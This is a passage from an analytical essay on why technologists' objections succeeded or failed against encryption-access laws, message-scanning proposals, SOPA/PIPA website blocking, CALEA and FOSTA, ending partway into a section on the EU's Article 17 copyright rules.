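This finds only pictures that the clearinghouse already has. To find new pictures, or adults grooming children in text messages, companies need machine-learning models that predict what a picture or conversation contains.

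Supporters say, correctly, that scanning avoids the older objection because nobody keeps a copy of a key. Forward secrecy and authenticated encryption still work. Apple announced such a system in August 2021 for photos being uploaded to iCloud, and dropped the plan in December 2022.

Abelson, Anderson and colleagues (2021) replied in *Bugs in our Pockets* that encryption is of little use if software has already searched the message. Unlike a wiretap order, which names a suspect, scanning searches everybody. They also expected governments to extend the list of fingerprints. Users cannot tell what the fingerprints represent, so a government could add pictures that are legal but embarrassing to it. A software update could also extend the search to text or sound.

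Unlike the argument about keys, which depends mainly on engineering, the argument about the list depends on a forecast of what governments will do. The forecast had some support, since European governments were already talking about terrorism and organized crime as well as child abuse. But companies have scanned their own servers since the mid-2000s, and governments could misuse those lists too. The paper answers that a phone is a private space and a social network's server is not. Many people will accept this, though it is more a moral claim than a technical one.

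Errors are a more practical problem. Suppose an app carries a billion pictures a day, 1,000 of which show abuse. If the software catches all 1,000 but wrongly flags one innocent picture in 100,000, it would also flag about 10,000 innocent pictures a day, and about ten of every eleven reports would be wrong. Matching known pictures produces fewer errors than trying to identify new ones, which is why negotiators in Europe are still arguing about the difference.

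### The United States: the Burr–Feinstein draft, 2016

In December 2015 two attackers killed 14 people in San Bernardino, California. The Justice Department later persuaded a judge to order Apple to write software that would open one attacker's iPhone. Apple fought the order, arguing that only Congress could authorize such a demand. On April 13, 2016, Senators Richard Burr and Dianne Feinstein, the leaders of the Senate Intelligence Committee, released a draft bill that would do so.

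Poplin (2016), in *Burr-Feinstein Encryption Legislation Officially Released*, reproduced the senators' summary of their bill. A company that received a court order in a serious criminal case would have to supply the data in "an intelligible format" or give the technical help needed to do so. The government would pay reasonable costs and could not require any particular design. But a company cannot decrypt data without a key, so it would still have had to choose a design in which somebody kept one.

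The technology company coalition Reform Government Surveillance and three trade groups repeated the security and market arguments of the 1990s in their *Letter to Chairman Burr and Vice-Chairman Feinstein Regarding Encryption* (2016). They also warned that other governments would demand the same access.

By late May the bill had no chance of advancing, according to Reuters' *Here's Where The Push for Encryption Law Is* (2016). The White House had already declined to endorse or oppose it, Fortune (2016) reported, partly because federal agencies disagreed. Comey and the Justice Department wanted access, but the Commerce and State departments and the president's technology advisers opposed them. Some CIA and NSA officials feared that a law would interfere with their own encryption. Senator Lindsey Graham, a Republican who had supported the Justice Department, changed sides in March and credited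 briefings from "people in the intel community". Senator Ron Wyden promised a filibuster, and the House never took up the cause. Meanwhile, the FBI got into the iPhone without Apple's help and privately conceded that it had found nothing of value.

Technologists' arguments seem to have mattered here mainly because people inside the security agencies shared them. Graham could dismiss a letter from Apple's trade association as self-interest more easily than a warning from intelligence officers. But the companies' political influence may also have helped, because the administration was reluctant to fight the technology industry in an election year.

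In September, Sanchez (2016) reported in *Feinstein-Burr 2.0* that the sponsors' offices were circulating revisions. In June 2020 three Republican senators, including Graham, introduced another bill to compel decryption, the Lawful Access to Encrypted Data Act. It did not pass either. Reuters found that American companies sped up their encryption work after the Apple case, so each new bill would have had to undo more than the last.

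### Australia: the Assistance and Access Act, 2018

Australia's government introduced its bill in September 2018. The bill would let police and intelligence agencies ask a company for voluntary help, issue a notice compelling it to use capabilities it already had, or issue a *technical capability notice* compelling it to build a new one. Apple, many cryptographers and civil-liberties groups, and a trade group representing Google and Facebook objected that the new capabilities would weaken security for everyone.

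The government responded with a clause that forbids agencies from making a company build a "systemic weakness" into its products. Parliament defined this as a weakness affecting a whole class of technology, and excluded weaknesses that a company introduces selectively into a particular person's devices. Engineers doubted that companies could confine a weakness to those devices. In the San Bernardino case, the FBI wanted software to open one phone, but Apple feared that the same software could open others.

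On December 6, 2018, Parliament's last sitting day of the year, the Labor opposition wanted to amend the bill and had a chance of getting its amendments through the Senate. But the House of Representatives had already gone home, so an amended bill would have had to wait until the new year, and the government had warned of terrorist attacks over Christmas. Labor's leader, Bill Shorten, withdrew the amendments that evening, and his party voted for the bill in return for a promise to consider changes later. An election was a few months away, and Labor probably did not want to be blamed for an attack.

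Foreign governments sided with the supporters. In August 2018 ministers from the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand had jointly warned companies that they might legislate if obstacles to lawful access continued. Signal, an encrypted messaging app, said it could not build a back door, but no major messaging company left the country.

### Britain: a scanning power and a secret order

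Britain's Online Safety Act of 2023 lets Ofcom, the communications regulator, require a service to use approved technology to find child-abuse material, including in private messages. For an end-to-end encrypted app, that would in practice mean scanning messages on the user's phone. Signal's president, Meredith Whittaker, said the company would leave Britain rather than weaken its encryption, and WhatsApp said it would sooner be blocked there than weaken its own.

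In September 2023, near the end of the bill's passage, a minister told the House of Lords that Ofcom could require scanning only where this was "technically feasible" and the technology met minimum standards of accuracy. Some campaigners declared victory, but the government insisted that its policy had not changed, and the scanning power became law the next month. The companies had delayed its use, but a later government could decide that the conditions had been met.

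The order to Apple came under another law, the Investigatory Powers Act of 2016, which lets the home secretary issue technical capability notices much like Australia's. In early 2025 the government secretly gave Apple a notice aimed at Advanced Data Protection. Apple withdrew the feature from British users that February (Martin, 2026, *UK court confirms British government served Apple with secret encryption notice*). It also brought a case before the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, which hears complaints about surveillance. Privacy International, Liberty and two individuals filed their own case in March.

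Withdrawing its strongest protection from Britain, rather than weakening it, was a poor way for Apple to resist, because it gave the British government much of the access it wanted at home. Without the feature, Apple holds the keys to British customers' accounts and can decrypt them when it receives a lawful demand.

American pressure had more effect for a while. The three judges in the case, Carmichael, Chamberlain and Johnson (2026), list the public statements. In July 2025 the *Financial Times* quoted a British official as saying that the American vice president was "very annoyed" and that the Home Office would have to back down. On August 19 Tulsi Gabbard, then the US director of national intelligence, announced that Britain had agreed to drop its demand. Six weeks later the *Financial Times* reported that Britain had issued a new order in September and that the Americans were no longer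 pressing it to retreat. The new order covers only British users, according to Constantin (2026), in *Apple fights the UK's narrowed iCloud backdoor order*. Limiting the order this way protected Americans' data, which was the concern Gabbard had raised.

The tribunal dismissed Apple's first case because circumstances had changed, and Apple started a second in July 2026. On November 19, 2026, the judges publicly confirmed that the government had given Apple a notice. Keenan and Basri (2026), in *The Ticker Tape*, call this the first time any court has confirmed such an order against the government's wishes. The tribunal has not yet decided whether the order is lawful. The parties expect a full hearing in the first half of 2027, with important parts held in private.

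Secrecy limits opponents because they cannot organize a petition against an order they have not heard of. According to a letter to the tribunal from Wyden and Representative Warren Davidson, even after the press had reported this order, Britain let Apple discuss it with the American vice president and attorney general but forbade the company to go into detail with Congress.

### The European Union: from compulsory to voluntary scanning

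In May 2022 the European Commission proposed a regulation on child sexual abuse material that would have let authorities order services to scan private messages, including encrypted ones. Opponents called it "Chat Control". The European Parliament rejected the scanning of encrypted messages in November 2023, but the proposal also needed approval from the Council, where national governments argued about it for two more years.

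A proposal passes the Council with the votes of at least 55% of the member states, representing at least 65% of the EU's population. Four or more governments representing more than 35% of the population can therefore block it, and Germany alone has nearly a fifth. In October 2025 Denmark, which chaired the Council, planned a vote on compulsory scanning. Whittaker said that Signal would leave Europe if it passed. Germany's justice minister then ruled out scanning people's messages without suspicion, and Denmark cancelled the vote. By the end of the month Denmark had dropped compulsory scanning. Signal had no vote, but German officials had heard the technologists' case for years, and it is hard to say how much that case influenced their decision.

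On November 26, 2025, EU governments agreed on a version of “Chat Control” without compulsory scanning. Critics quoted in *EU Council Approves New “Chat Control” Mandate* (Tsai, 2025) said it would still push services to scan "voluntarily" by rewarding those that did and penalizing the rest.

In 2026, opponents of message scanning in the EU won a victory that lasted only months. A temporary law had allowed companies to scan unencrypted messages voluntarily. In March, the European Parliament voted against part of the law's renewal by a single vote, according to the campaigner Patrick Breyer, and the law lapsed. That summer, Parliament's president, Roberta Metsola, used a procedural manoeuvre to revive it. The renewed law runs until April 3, 2028, according to anoni.net's *Encryption and the scope of voluntary scanning in the EU's Chat Control* (2026).

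Negotiators have provisionally taken end-to-end encrypted messages out of the permanent regulation. The remaining dispute is mostly about other private messages. Meister (2026), in *Trilog zur Chatkontrolle geht in entscheidende Phase*, explained in June that the Council wants services to be free to scan all their users, while Parliament wants compulsory scanning of suspects only. Parliament also insists that a judge approve each scan and that it search only for known material. Talks on September 29 failed to settle this. Alexandersson (2026), in *Chat Control 2*, a Swedish campaigner's summary of Council papers, adds that some governments in the Council oppose targeted orders, while others oppose indiscriminate ones.

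By November, Ireland, which now chairs the Council, was considering bypassing Parliament's negotiators and appealing to the leaders of its political groups, according to a German diplomatic cable described by Rudl (2026) in *EU-Rat will für mehr Überwachung offenbar tricksen*. Ireland reportedly denied having contacted the group leaders. By December 1, 594 researchers (The Brussels Times, *Nearly 600 researchers urge EU to reject 'Chat Control' proposal*, 2026) had signed a letter against the proposals, warning that detection tools are unreliable. Reuter (2026), in *Zivilgesellschaft warnt vor Ausweitung der Überwachung*, reported that important points were still open on December 2, with the next round of talks due on December 8.

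### Why the proposals came back

| Proposal | Who could stop it | Did companies threaten to leave? | Foreign governments | What happened to the technical objection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burr–Feinstein draft | Senators, the House, the president | Not prominently | No visible role | Persuaded enough officials |
| Australian Act | Labor, with help in the Senate | Not prominently | Allies backed access | Overruled by a legal definition |
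| British scanning power | Parliament | Signal did; WhatsApp said it would accept a block | No decisive role | Postponed until scanning is "feasible" |
| British order to Apple | The home secretary; now the tribunal | Apple withdrew one feature | The US won a narrower order | Not yet decided in court |
| EU regulation | Parliament, or a blocking minority of governments | Signal did | No decisive role outside the EU | Avoided by leaving out encrypted messages |

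No government produced a design that the cryptographers accepted as safe. Where opponents won, they needed an ally who could block the proposal and had its own reasons to do so, such as an intelligence agency worried about its own encryption or a German minister who objected to mass surveillance. It is less clear that threats to leave worked. Signal's may have helped in Britain and Europe, but officials in both places had also heard other objections, and Apple's withdrawal did not stop the British government from issuing a second order.

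Repeated attempts favour the supporters of these proposals. If opponents had an 80% chance of defeating each attempt, and the attempts were independent, they would have only about a one in three chance of defeating five in a row. Real attempts are not independent, because supporters learn from a defeat and often return asking for less. Britain's second order left out foreigners, and the EU's governments dropped compulsory scanning. Still, a company that has kept strong encryption through ten years of such attempts has gained a good deal, even if its lawyers have to defend it again every year.

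An expiry date can reverse this advantage. When Europe's temporary scanning law expired in 2026, its supporters, rather than its opponents, had to assemble a majority, and for a few months they did not have one. They will need another majority by April 2028 unless the permanent regulation passes first.

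## SOPA and PIPA: how an online protest stopped two bills

Congress shelved SOPA and PIPA in January 2012, and website blocking stayed off its agenda until January 2025, so this defeat lasted longer than most of the encryption defeats. Much of the campaign was public, which makes it easier to see what moved legislators than in the Clipper case.

### What the bills would have done

Copyright owners already had a remedy against piracy on American websites. Under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998, a company that hosts other people's files must take down a particular song or film when the owner complains. This is little use against a site whose operators and servers are abroad. SOPA, in the House, and PIPA, in the Senate, therefore aimed at the companies that connected a foreign site to its American visitors and their money:

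- Internet providers would stop the site's name from working.
- Search engines would remove links to it.
- Payment companies would stop handling its transactions.
- Advertising networks would stop doing business with it.

The Justice Department could seek court orders for all four. Copyright owners could act on their own against a site's payments and advertising, and SOPA as first written let them start by sending the company a notice, before any court had ruled on the site. In *Seven Lessons from SOPA/PIPA/Megaupload and Four Proposals*, Benkler (2012), a Harvard law professor who opposed the bills, argued that this was their main purpose and that the studios wanted to cripple whole sites without having to prove specific infringements.

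The film and music industries and the US Chamber of Commerce backed the bills, saying piracy cost the American economy $58 billion a year in output and more than 370,000 jobs. Julian Sanchez of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, rebutted the $58 billion figure in January 2012. According to Benkler, Congress's auditors had found in 2010 that federal agencies relied on the industry's studies and had no credible numbers of their own. Foreign piracy could still have been a serious problem, but nobody had a good estimate of how serious.

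### The engineers' objection

The domain name system (DNS) turns a name such as senate.gov into the numerical address that computers use to reach a site. A user's computer normally requests this address from the internet provider's DNS server, which gets it from a server that the site's owner controls.

PIPA would have made the provider's server give a false answer for a pirate site, so that visitors landed on a notice from the Attorney General instead. In May 2011 five DNS specialists explained what was wrong with this. Crocker, Dagon and colleagues (2011), in *Security and Other Technical Concerns Raised by the DNS Filtering Requirements*, pointed to a clash with DNSSEC, a security upgrade that engineers had been developing since the mid-1990s:

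1. An ordinary DNS answer carries no proof of where it came from. A criminal who can forge one can send a bank's customers to a copy of the bank's website.
2. With DNSSEC, the owner of a name signs its answers with a secret key, and the user's software checks the signature.
3. An internet provider doesn't have the pirate site's key, so it cannot sign the false answer that the law requires.
4. Software that checks signatures will reject this answer, just as it would reject a criminal's forgery, and the visitor will never see the notice.
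5. The provider could give no answer at all, but the software could not tell a court order from an attack. If it responded to failed lookups by accepting unsigned answers, criminals could cause failures on purpose.

The first four steps are hard to dispute, but they apply only to redirection, which PIPA would have ordered and DNSSEC was designed to detect. Congress could have avoided the problem by asking providers to give no answer instead. The fifth step depends on how programmers handle failures. The paper also acknowledged that few applications checked signatures themselves yet, so the damage would mostly have fallen on a system that engineers were still building. But the government had promoted DNSSEC under three presidents, and the Obama administration had celebrated its launch across the global DNS less than a year earlier.

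The paper also argued that blocking would be easy to evade. A blocked pirate site would stay online, and anyone could reach it by switching to a DNS server outside the United States. The site could offer to make the switch with one click. The new server would then handle every lookup from that computer, so a teenager looking for free films could expose a parent's online banking to whoever ran the server.

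Supporters of blocking replied that few people would trust a foreign server or put up with a slower one. Crocker and colleagues answered that the delay would be a few tenths of a second and that many users wouldn't know they had switched. Nobody had measured how many people would switch. The more who did, the less blocking would reduce piracy and the more people it would expose to fraud.

Blocking can also hit the wrong sites. In early 2011, federal agents seized the domain mooo.com and mistakenly took down more than 84,000 sites that used addresses under it.

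The five authors wanted Congress to remove PIPA's DNS provisions, but they supported copyright enforcement and would have accepted a law with the bill's other remedies. In a follow-up on the industry site CircleID (2011), one of them wrote that all five owned copyrights and didn't believe that "content wants to be free".

### From COICA to the blackout

In September 2010, Senators Orrin Hatch and Patrick Leahy, who had been a critic of Clipper, introduced the first version of the bill, the Combating Online Infringement and Counterfeits Act (COICA). Within days, 87 internet engineers sent the Senate Judiciary Committee a letter opposing it, and a new left-leaning group, Demand Progress, began a petition that eventually collected over 300,000 signatures. The committee still approved the bill in November, but Senator Ron Wyden blocked it until the session ended.

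Leahy tried again with PIPA in May 2011, and Wyden placed another hold. In June a group of venture capitalists wrote to Congress that the bill would endanger innovation. Representative Lamar Smith introduced SOPA on October 26. On November 16, his committee heard from the film industry, Pfizer, Google and others. eWeek's *Security Experts Blast House Anti-Piracy Bill's DNS Filtering Provisions* (2011) covered the hearing. The same day, several small groups held a protest called American Censorship Day. They encouraged website owners to black out parts of their pages and gave visitors a way to contact their representatives. The blogging site Tumblr took part.

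Companies that supported the bills then began to change sides. On December 21 the House Judiciary Committee published a list of corporate supporters to show that businesses supported SOPA. A user of the discussion site Reddit noticed Go Daddy, which registers web addresses, on the list and proposed that its customers switch to other companies. Go Daddy dropped its support two days after the list came out.

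Reddit announced on January 10, 2012, that it would go dark for a day on January 18. More than 2,000 people took part in Wikipedia's decision to join. Before the blackout, Leahy offered to have PIPA's DNS-blocking provision studied before it took effect, and Smith said he would remove DNS blocking from SOPA. On January 14, the White House responded to petitions that had more than 50,000 signatures. It called piracy a real problem but said it would not support a bill that restricted free expression or made the internet less secure, and it specifically criticized interference with DNS.

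So the engineers had won most of what they asked for four days before the blackout. The rules on search engines, payments and advertising were still in the bills. If the campaign had ended there, Congress might have passed a reshaped law. (The sponsors knew by then that a blackout was coming, so the technical argument doesn't deserve all the credit for their retreat.)

On January 18 Wikipedia replaced its English-language articles with a protest page, and Google linked to a petition from its home page. Estimates of how many other sites joined range from thousands, in Benkler, Roberts and colleagues' *Social Mobilization and the Networked Public Sphere* (2013), to tens of thousands, in R Street's *ISP Site Blocking Is Not the Way to Combat Online Piracy*. Millions of people signed Google's petition. The *Los Angeles Times*, cited by Guzman (2012), reported that 8 million used Wikipedia's page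 to look up their representatives. Benkler and colleagues say that several million people phoned or emailed Congress that day.

The journalism organization ProPublica was keeping a list of members who had taken a public position:

| Public position on the bills | January 18 | January 19 |
|---|---|---|
| Supporters | 80 | 65 |
| Opponents | 31 | 101 |

Supporters fell by 15 while opponents rose by 70, so most of the new opponents had probably not taken a public position before. Even on the 19th, more than two-thirds of the 535 members were on neither list. Opponents didn't need a majority to stop the bills, because PIPA needed 60 votes in the Senate and party leaders had little reason to make their members take an unpopular vote in an election year. The leaders of both efforts postponed the bills on January 20.

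### Small groups or large companies?

Benkler and colleagues tried to work out who had led the public debate. They started with nearly 5,000 online stories that mentioned one of the bills. Software followed the links in those stories to find more, and repeated this until it found no new ones. The final collection had 9,757 stories published between September 2010 and January 2012. The researchers mapped which sites linked to which, week by week, read the prominent stories and talked to some of the participants.

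Technology news sites and small organizations dominated the maps. Techdirt, a technology blog, received 337 links from other sites in the collection and EFF received 315, while the *New York Times* received 78. In the first two weeks after COICA appeared, *The Hill* was the only traditional news outlet to cover it. Well-known sites often passed on the work of obscure ones. Sanchez's criticism of the $58 billion figure, for instance, got few direct links, but Techdirt wrote about it, and Reddit and EFF sent readers there. The researchers concluded that a broad network of people and groups had beaten a well-funded lobby, and that backroom deals could not explain the result.

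Their evidence is good on who developed and spread the arguments, but much weaker on why members of Congress changed their minds. A link shows that one writer thought another worth citing, but not how many people read the page or whether anyone in Congress did. Google received only 64 links, fewer than the *New York Times*, though its home page probably put the protest in front of more people than every technology blog combined. The study also left out Facebook, Twitter, email and private meetings, which is where lobbying happens. The researchers acknowledged these gaps and wrote that nobody could clearly establish how much the early campaigners had influenced the larger companies. Benkler was also a partisan in the dispute and had called the outcome "exhilarating" a week after the blackout.

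The film industry mostly blamed the companies. Its statement before the protest, quoted in MarTech's *Why The Web Is Going Dark Over SOPA & PIPA*, called the blackout an "abuse of power" that turned users into "corporate pawns". Some academics partly agreed. A conference paper summarized on the research blog snurb.info described the big web companies' participation as a "corporate hijacking" of a protest that had begun with users. The technology industry's trade association, in its Project DISCO blog post *Reflections on SOPA* (2014), instead credited internet users with succeeding where internet businesses had failed.

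The best evidence for the corporate account is a meeting at Mozilla's headquarters on November 9, 2011, where technology companies, advocacy groups and academics discussed the bills. The meeting shows that companies and campaigners were coordinating more than two months before the blackout, and the blog Copyhype complains that popular histories left it out. But Copyhype's source, a *Boston Globe* article, says that the founders of Fight for the Future, a small group from Worcester, Massachusetts, phoned in to pitch a protest in which websites would close for a day. This suggests that the campaigners were recruiting the companies at least as much as the companies were using them.

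Comparing the November and January protests suggests that small groups could not have stopped the bills without the large sites' audiences. Small groups organized the November protest with much the same methods as the January one, and a month later Smith's committee was still working through SOPA. In January, when Wikipedia and Google took part, 70 more members of Congress declared their opposition in a day. The comparison is imperfect because by January Go Daddy had dropped its support, the White House had come out against the bills, and the campaigners had had two more months to organize. Ordinary lobbying doesn't seem to have been enough either, since Google, Facebook and Twitter had all signed a letter against the bills in November.

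A week after the blackout, Benkler guessed that the companies and the public had used each other, "a little bit of both". That seems about right, though Wikipedia doesn't fit neatly on either side. It had one of the largest audiences on the internet, but a nonprofit runs it and its volunteers debated the blackout in public, so legislators could not easily dismiss it as a company protecting its profits.

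### Why it rarely happens

Website owners had tried something similar in February 1996, when many turned their pages black over the Communications Decency Act, which restricted indecent material online. Dash (2012) points out in *The History and Future of Web Protest* that most of those protests came after the president had signed the law. The courts later struck down most of the law in a legal challenge that ran alongside EFF's online campaign. In July 2017 many large sites protested against the repeal of net neutrality, the rules that stopped internet providers from favouring some traffic over the rest. The Federal Communications Commission repealed the rules that December. Its commissioners are not elected, and the protesters were defending an existing policy against commissioners who already had the votes to repeal it.

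SOPA's opponents had several advantages. They acted before a scheduled Senate vote, and they only had to stop a specific bill in a system where bills can be blocked at many points. Copyright wasn't a partisan issue, so Demand Progress could work with the conservative group Don't Censor the Net. Benkler and colleagues add that the issue mattered most to people who knew how to build campaign websites, and they doubt that other causes could easily repeat the result. Even a large protest over copyright can fail, as one did when the EU adopted its copyright directive in 2019.

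The blackout also suited the complaint unusually well, because opponents said the bills would make websites disappear, and for a day people saw what that was like. A company can't show the burden of a safety audit by shutting down its site. Large sites also lose visitors and revenue during a blackout, and they would probably lose their users' patience if they held one every year. They also have to agree to act together. Benkler warned in 2012 that the interests of technology companies and their users would not always align as well as they had over SOPA.

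### The return of website blocking

The day after the blackout, the Justice Department used its existing powers to shut down Megaupload, a large file-sharing service based in Hong Kong. In 2011, studios and record companies had reached a private agreement with five big internet providers to warn customers suspected of piracy. The warnings began in 2013 and ended in 2017. According to EFF, the companies that had supported blocking in 2012 turned to foreign legislatures. Copyright owners also kept asking American courts for blocking orders, and often got them without a new law.

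In February 2012 a law journal note, BTLJ's *When the Net Went Dark* (2012), described both bills as "permanently stalled". Two of SOPA's opponents later helped revive the bills' central idea, site blocking. Representative Zoe Lofgren, a California Democrat, introduced the Foreign Anti-Digital Piracy Act in January 2025. Representative Darrell Issa, a Republican who had written an alternative to SOPA with Wyden, drafted another blocking bill. Four senators introduced the Block BEARD Act in July 2025, described in IPWatchdog's *Bipartisan Bill Would Allow Courts to Compel ISP Blocking* (2025). The head of the film studios' association had met Lofgren to develop legislation before she introduced her bill, according to The Capitol Forum's *Issa Says He Plans to Unveil Anti-Piracy Bill This Week* (2026). The studios had probably learned from 2012 to negotiate early with likely opponents.

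Issa formally introduced his bill in September 2026, and on September 24 Lofgren and the senators combined theirs into the DEFEND IP Act (Congresswoman Zoe Lofgren's *Lofgren, Cline, Tillis, Coons, Blackburn, and Schiff Lead Bipartisan Bill* (2026)). Both bills require a court order before anyone has to block a site. R Street, a think tank that opposes blocking, conceded that the 2025 proposals were far narrower than SOPA and PIPA. According to Skeete's *DEFEND IP Act*, a summary for students, orders under the combined bill would last a year, be renewable, and bind only internet providers with at least 50,000 subscribers.

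The new bills reach further in one respect, though. Crocker and colleagues had warned that users would switch to another DNS server, and both bills would cover the large DNS services that people switch to, such as Google's and Cloudflare's. Most countries with blocking laws don't apply them to such companies, according to PYMNTS. Issa's bill also covers VPNs with more than 100,000 American users. A VPN routes a user's traffic through another computer, often abroad. Van der Sar notes in *U.S. Site Blocking Bill Adds VPNs to the List of Blocking Intermediaries* that Issa's bill doesn't explain how a VPN should carry out an order. The DEFEND IP Act doesn't cover VPNs. Benkler had predicted in 2012 that the studios would have to extend controls to more and more kinds of company, because each form of control left a way around it.

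The arguments have changed little. EFF opposes both bills, and Mullin (2026) argues in *Congress Has Another Site-Blocking Bill, And This One Targets VPNs* that blocking would undermine basic internet infrastructure. Butler (2026) makes much the same case in *Site Blocking Would Break More Than Piracy*, written for a coalition of libraries, start-ups and civil-liberties groups. Supporters answer that the drafters have added safeguards for lawful sites. They can now also point to other countries' experience, as The Capitol Forum does in the title *America Is the Last Holdout on Site Blocking*. Both bills will lapse in early January 2027 unless Congress passes them first, and Issa can't reintroduce his because he is retiring.

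## Laws that passed over technologists' objections

The campaigns against Clipper and SOPA both had letters from experts, large petitions and alliances between companies and civil-liberties groups. Victories alone can't show that these tactics win campaigns, because the campaigns that failed may have used them too.

Suppose that 90 of 100 campaigns include a letter from engineers, that the letters make no difference, and that half of the campaigns succeed. Of the 50 winners, 45 would have a letter. Someone who studied only the winners would see letters in nearly every campaign and miss that 45 of the 50 losers had one too. Political scientists call this mistake selecting on the dependent variable.

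A 1994 American wiretapping law, Article 17 of the European Union's 2019 copyright directive, FOSTA, and Australia's encryption law all passed over technologists' objections. At least three explanations for these defeats are worth testing. The industry may have split, the law's supporters may have had identifiable victims on their side, or a well-organized rival industry may have wanted the law.

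### CALEA: telephone networks built for wiretapping

American telephone companies have had to help with court-ordered wiretaps since 1970, but at first no law governed how they built their networks. By the early 1990s, mobile phones, call forwarding and digital switches had made some calls hard to isolate. The FBI wanted Congress to require companies to design their systems so that the police could always tap them.

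The FBI's first proposals covered "every business and institution in the country" that provided electronic communications, and would have banned new services that the police could not tap, according to the House Judiciary Committee's *Telecommunications Carrier Assistance to the Government* (1994). The FBI's proposals stalled from 1992 until its director, Louis Freeh, lobbied for a law, according to MIT OpenCourseWare (2005).

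In April 1994 the FBI gave Congress details of 183 cases in which investigators ran into technical problems. The largest group, 54 cases, involved the limited capacity of mobile networks. The FBI supplied the details in confidence, so the public saw only a tally. EPIC, a privacy group that had requested the government's records, was still not convinced the bill was necessary. But Congress's auditors agreed that the problem was real, and the telephone companies' chief spokesman conceded that some new services would probably hinder wiretaps.

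Congress passed the bill that October without a recorded vote in either chamber. By then the *Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act* (1994), or CALEA, was much narrower than what the FBI had first asked for:

- "Information services" such as email and internet access did not have to build in wiretapping features, though their owners still had to obey individual wiretap orders.
- Congress authorized $500 million to refit existing equipment. If the government didn't pay for a refit, equipment installed by January 1, 1995, counted as compliant until its next major upgrade.
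- The police could not dictate a design or ban a new service, and industry bodies could write the technical standards.
- A telephone company did not have to decrypt a customer's calls unless it had supplied the encryption and held the key.
- Investigators needed a court order, instead of just a subpoena, to see whom a person had emailed.

CALEA therefore counts as a reshaped law. Its encryption clause particularly disappointed some officials. MIT OpenCourseWare cites declassified documents from 1991 that called the wiretapping bill a "beachhead we can exploit for the encryption fix".

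Some digital-rights advocates helped negotiate these changes. EFF had strongly opposed the original bill, but its policy director, Jerry Berman, worked with the sponsors on a new one. EFF's position on the new bill was not entirely clear. An MIT course essay, *The Digital Telephony Act (CALEA)*, describes EFF as supporting it, while EPIC and the ACLU opposed it. But when the bill's main House author wrote a memo defending it, EFF forwarded the memo to internet users with a warning that it did not represent EFF's policy.

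The main reason to negotiate was that a law seemed likely to pass anyway. EFF (1994) reported after a September hearing that many members of the subcommittee seemed swayed by the FBI's lobbying, and that Freeh had called passage that year a "drop-dead issue". Negotiators could at least get better privacy rules for email. They also saw a benefit in public funding, since the FBI would have to account for what it bought. But their help could make a surveillance law look respectable, and the exemptions might not last.

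The internet exemption survived intact for about eleven years. The 1994 text let the Federal Communications Commission extend CALEA to services that replaced a substantial part of local telephone service. In September 2005 the commission ruled that the law covered broadband providers and internet telephone services that connect to ordinary phones, according to Wikipedia's *Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act*. Email and messaging apps stayed outside it, which is one reason the FBI later needed something like the Burr–Feinstein draft. The refit was also slow. Congress didn't approve the money until 1996, and thirteen years after the law passed, carriers were still making the changes, according to the Congressional Research Service (2007).

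Opponents had also warned that built-in access would make networks less secure. In November 2024 American officials said hackers linked to the Chinese government had broken into several telecommunications companies and copied some information that the police had requested under court orders. It isn't clear how much the access required by CALEA helped the hackers, but opponents had feared this kind of theft.

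The market argument that worked against Clipper did not apply to CALEA, because the law covered regulated companies with domestic networks, and their American competitors had to follow the same rules. The companies could still object to the cost, but the government could address that objection by paying part of it.

### FOSTA: victims, amendments and a near-unanimous vote

Section 230 of a 1996 law protects websites from most lawsuits over what their users post, but it has never blocked federal criminal charges. In 2016, a federal appeals court held that the section prevented three women from suing Backpage, a classified-advertising site, over advertisements that traffickers had used to sell them when they were minors. Senate investigators reported in January 2017 that Backpage had removed words suggesting a child was for sale from advertisements and then published them.

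That August, Senators Rob Portman and Richard Blumenthal introduced the Stop Enabling Sex Traffickers Act (SESTA), which would let victims and state prosecutors go after such sites. Technology companies and digital-rights groups opposed it with an argument about incentives:

1. Under section 230, a site could search for trafficking without becoming liable for whatever it missed.
2. SESTA tied liability to what a site knew, and a site that searches for trafficking learns more than one that doesn't.
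3. So a cautious site would either stop searching or delete anything that looked suspicious, including a lot of lawful speech.

They also said that prosecutors could already charge sites like Backpage, and that closing such sites would push traffickers to places where the police would have more trouble finding them.

The Internet Association, which represented Google, Facebook and other large companies, opposed the Stop Enabling Sex Traffickers Act at a Senate hearing in September 2017. An argument about the incentives of website moderators was bound to sound weak beside the testimony that day from Yvonne Ambrose, whose 16-year-old daughter, Desiree Robinson, was murdered after a trafficker advertised her on Backpage.

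In November the sponsors amended the bill. The first version covered "knowing conduct" that assisted trafficking, which might have included running an ordinary website on purpose. The new version required a site to know that it was assisting trafficking, and limited state prosecutions to conduct that broke federal law. The Internet Association then endorsed the bill, but EFF and groups representing start-ups did not.

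The House combined SESTA with its own bill, FOSTA, which made it a crime to run a website with the intent to promote or facilitate prostitution. The combined bill passed the House 388 to 25 in February 2018 and the Senate 97 to 2 in March. Ron Wyden, who had blocked COICA and PIPA, was one of the two senators who voted no.

Some lawful speech disappeared immediately. Craigslist, another classified-advertising site, closed its personal ads two days after the Senate vote to avoid the risk of liability. The law was used much less in court. GAO's *Sex Trafficking* (2021), a review that FOSTA required from Congress's auditors, found that the Justice Department had brought one case under the new crime. Only one suit had sought damages for victims under that part of the law, and a court had dismissed it. Prosecutors said they had used the law so little because it was fairly new and they had done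 well with older ones. The government had seized Backpage five days before FOSTA became law.

GAO also found that many sites had moved overseas and that investigators had more trouble gathering evidence, much as opponents had predicted. But GAO attributed the moves to both the seizure and the new law, which came five days apart, so their effects are hard to separate.

Fight for the Future's *New GAO Report confirms* (2021) called the law a "disaster", and the headline of Roll Call's *Advocates for sex workers vindicated in Section 230 debate by new GAO report* (2021) described its critics as vindicated. The critics had a good case on enforcement, since there had been only one prosecution under the law, but Craigslist closed its personals section without being prosecuted. A law review article, *FOSTA in Legal Context* (2021), concluded that the law's practical consequences had far exceeded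 its legal ones. Supporters who wanted such sites to close may have considered that a success.

### Article 17: five million signatures

Before the EU's 2019 Copyright Directive, platforms in Europe mostly had to remove pirated material only after they learned of it. Article 17 of the directive makes a platform such as YouTube liable for unlicensed uploads unless it has made "best efforts" to get a licence, to keep out works that their owners have identified, and to stop removed copies from returning.

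Opponents argued that large platforms could comply only by using automatic filters. Software can recognize a song, but it has trouble telling whether a video copies the song or parodies it, and copyright law often permits parody. They also worried that smaller companies couldn't afford such filters, since Google said it had spent more than $100 million on its own.

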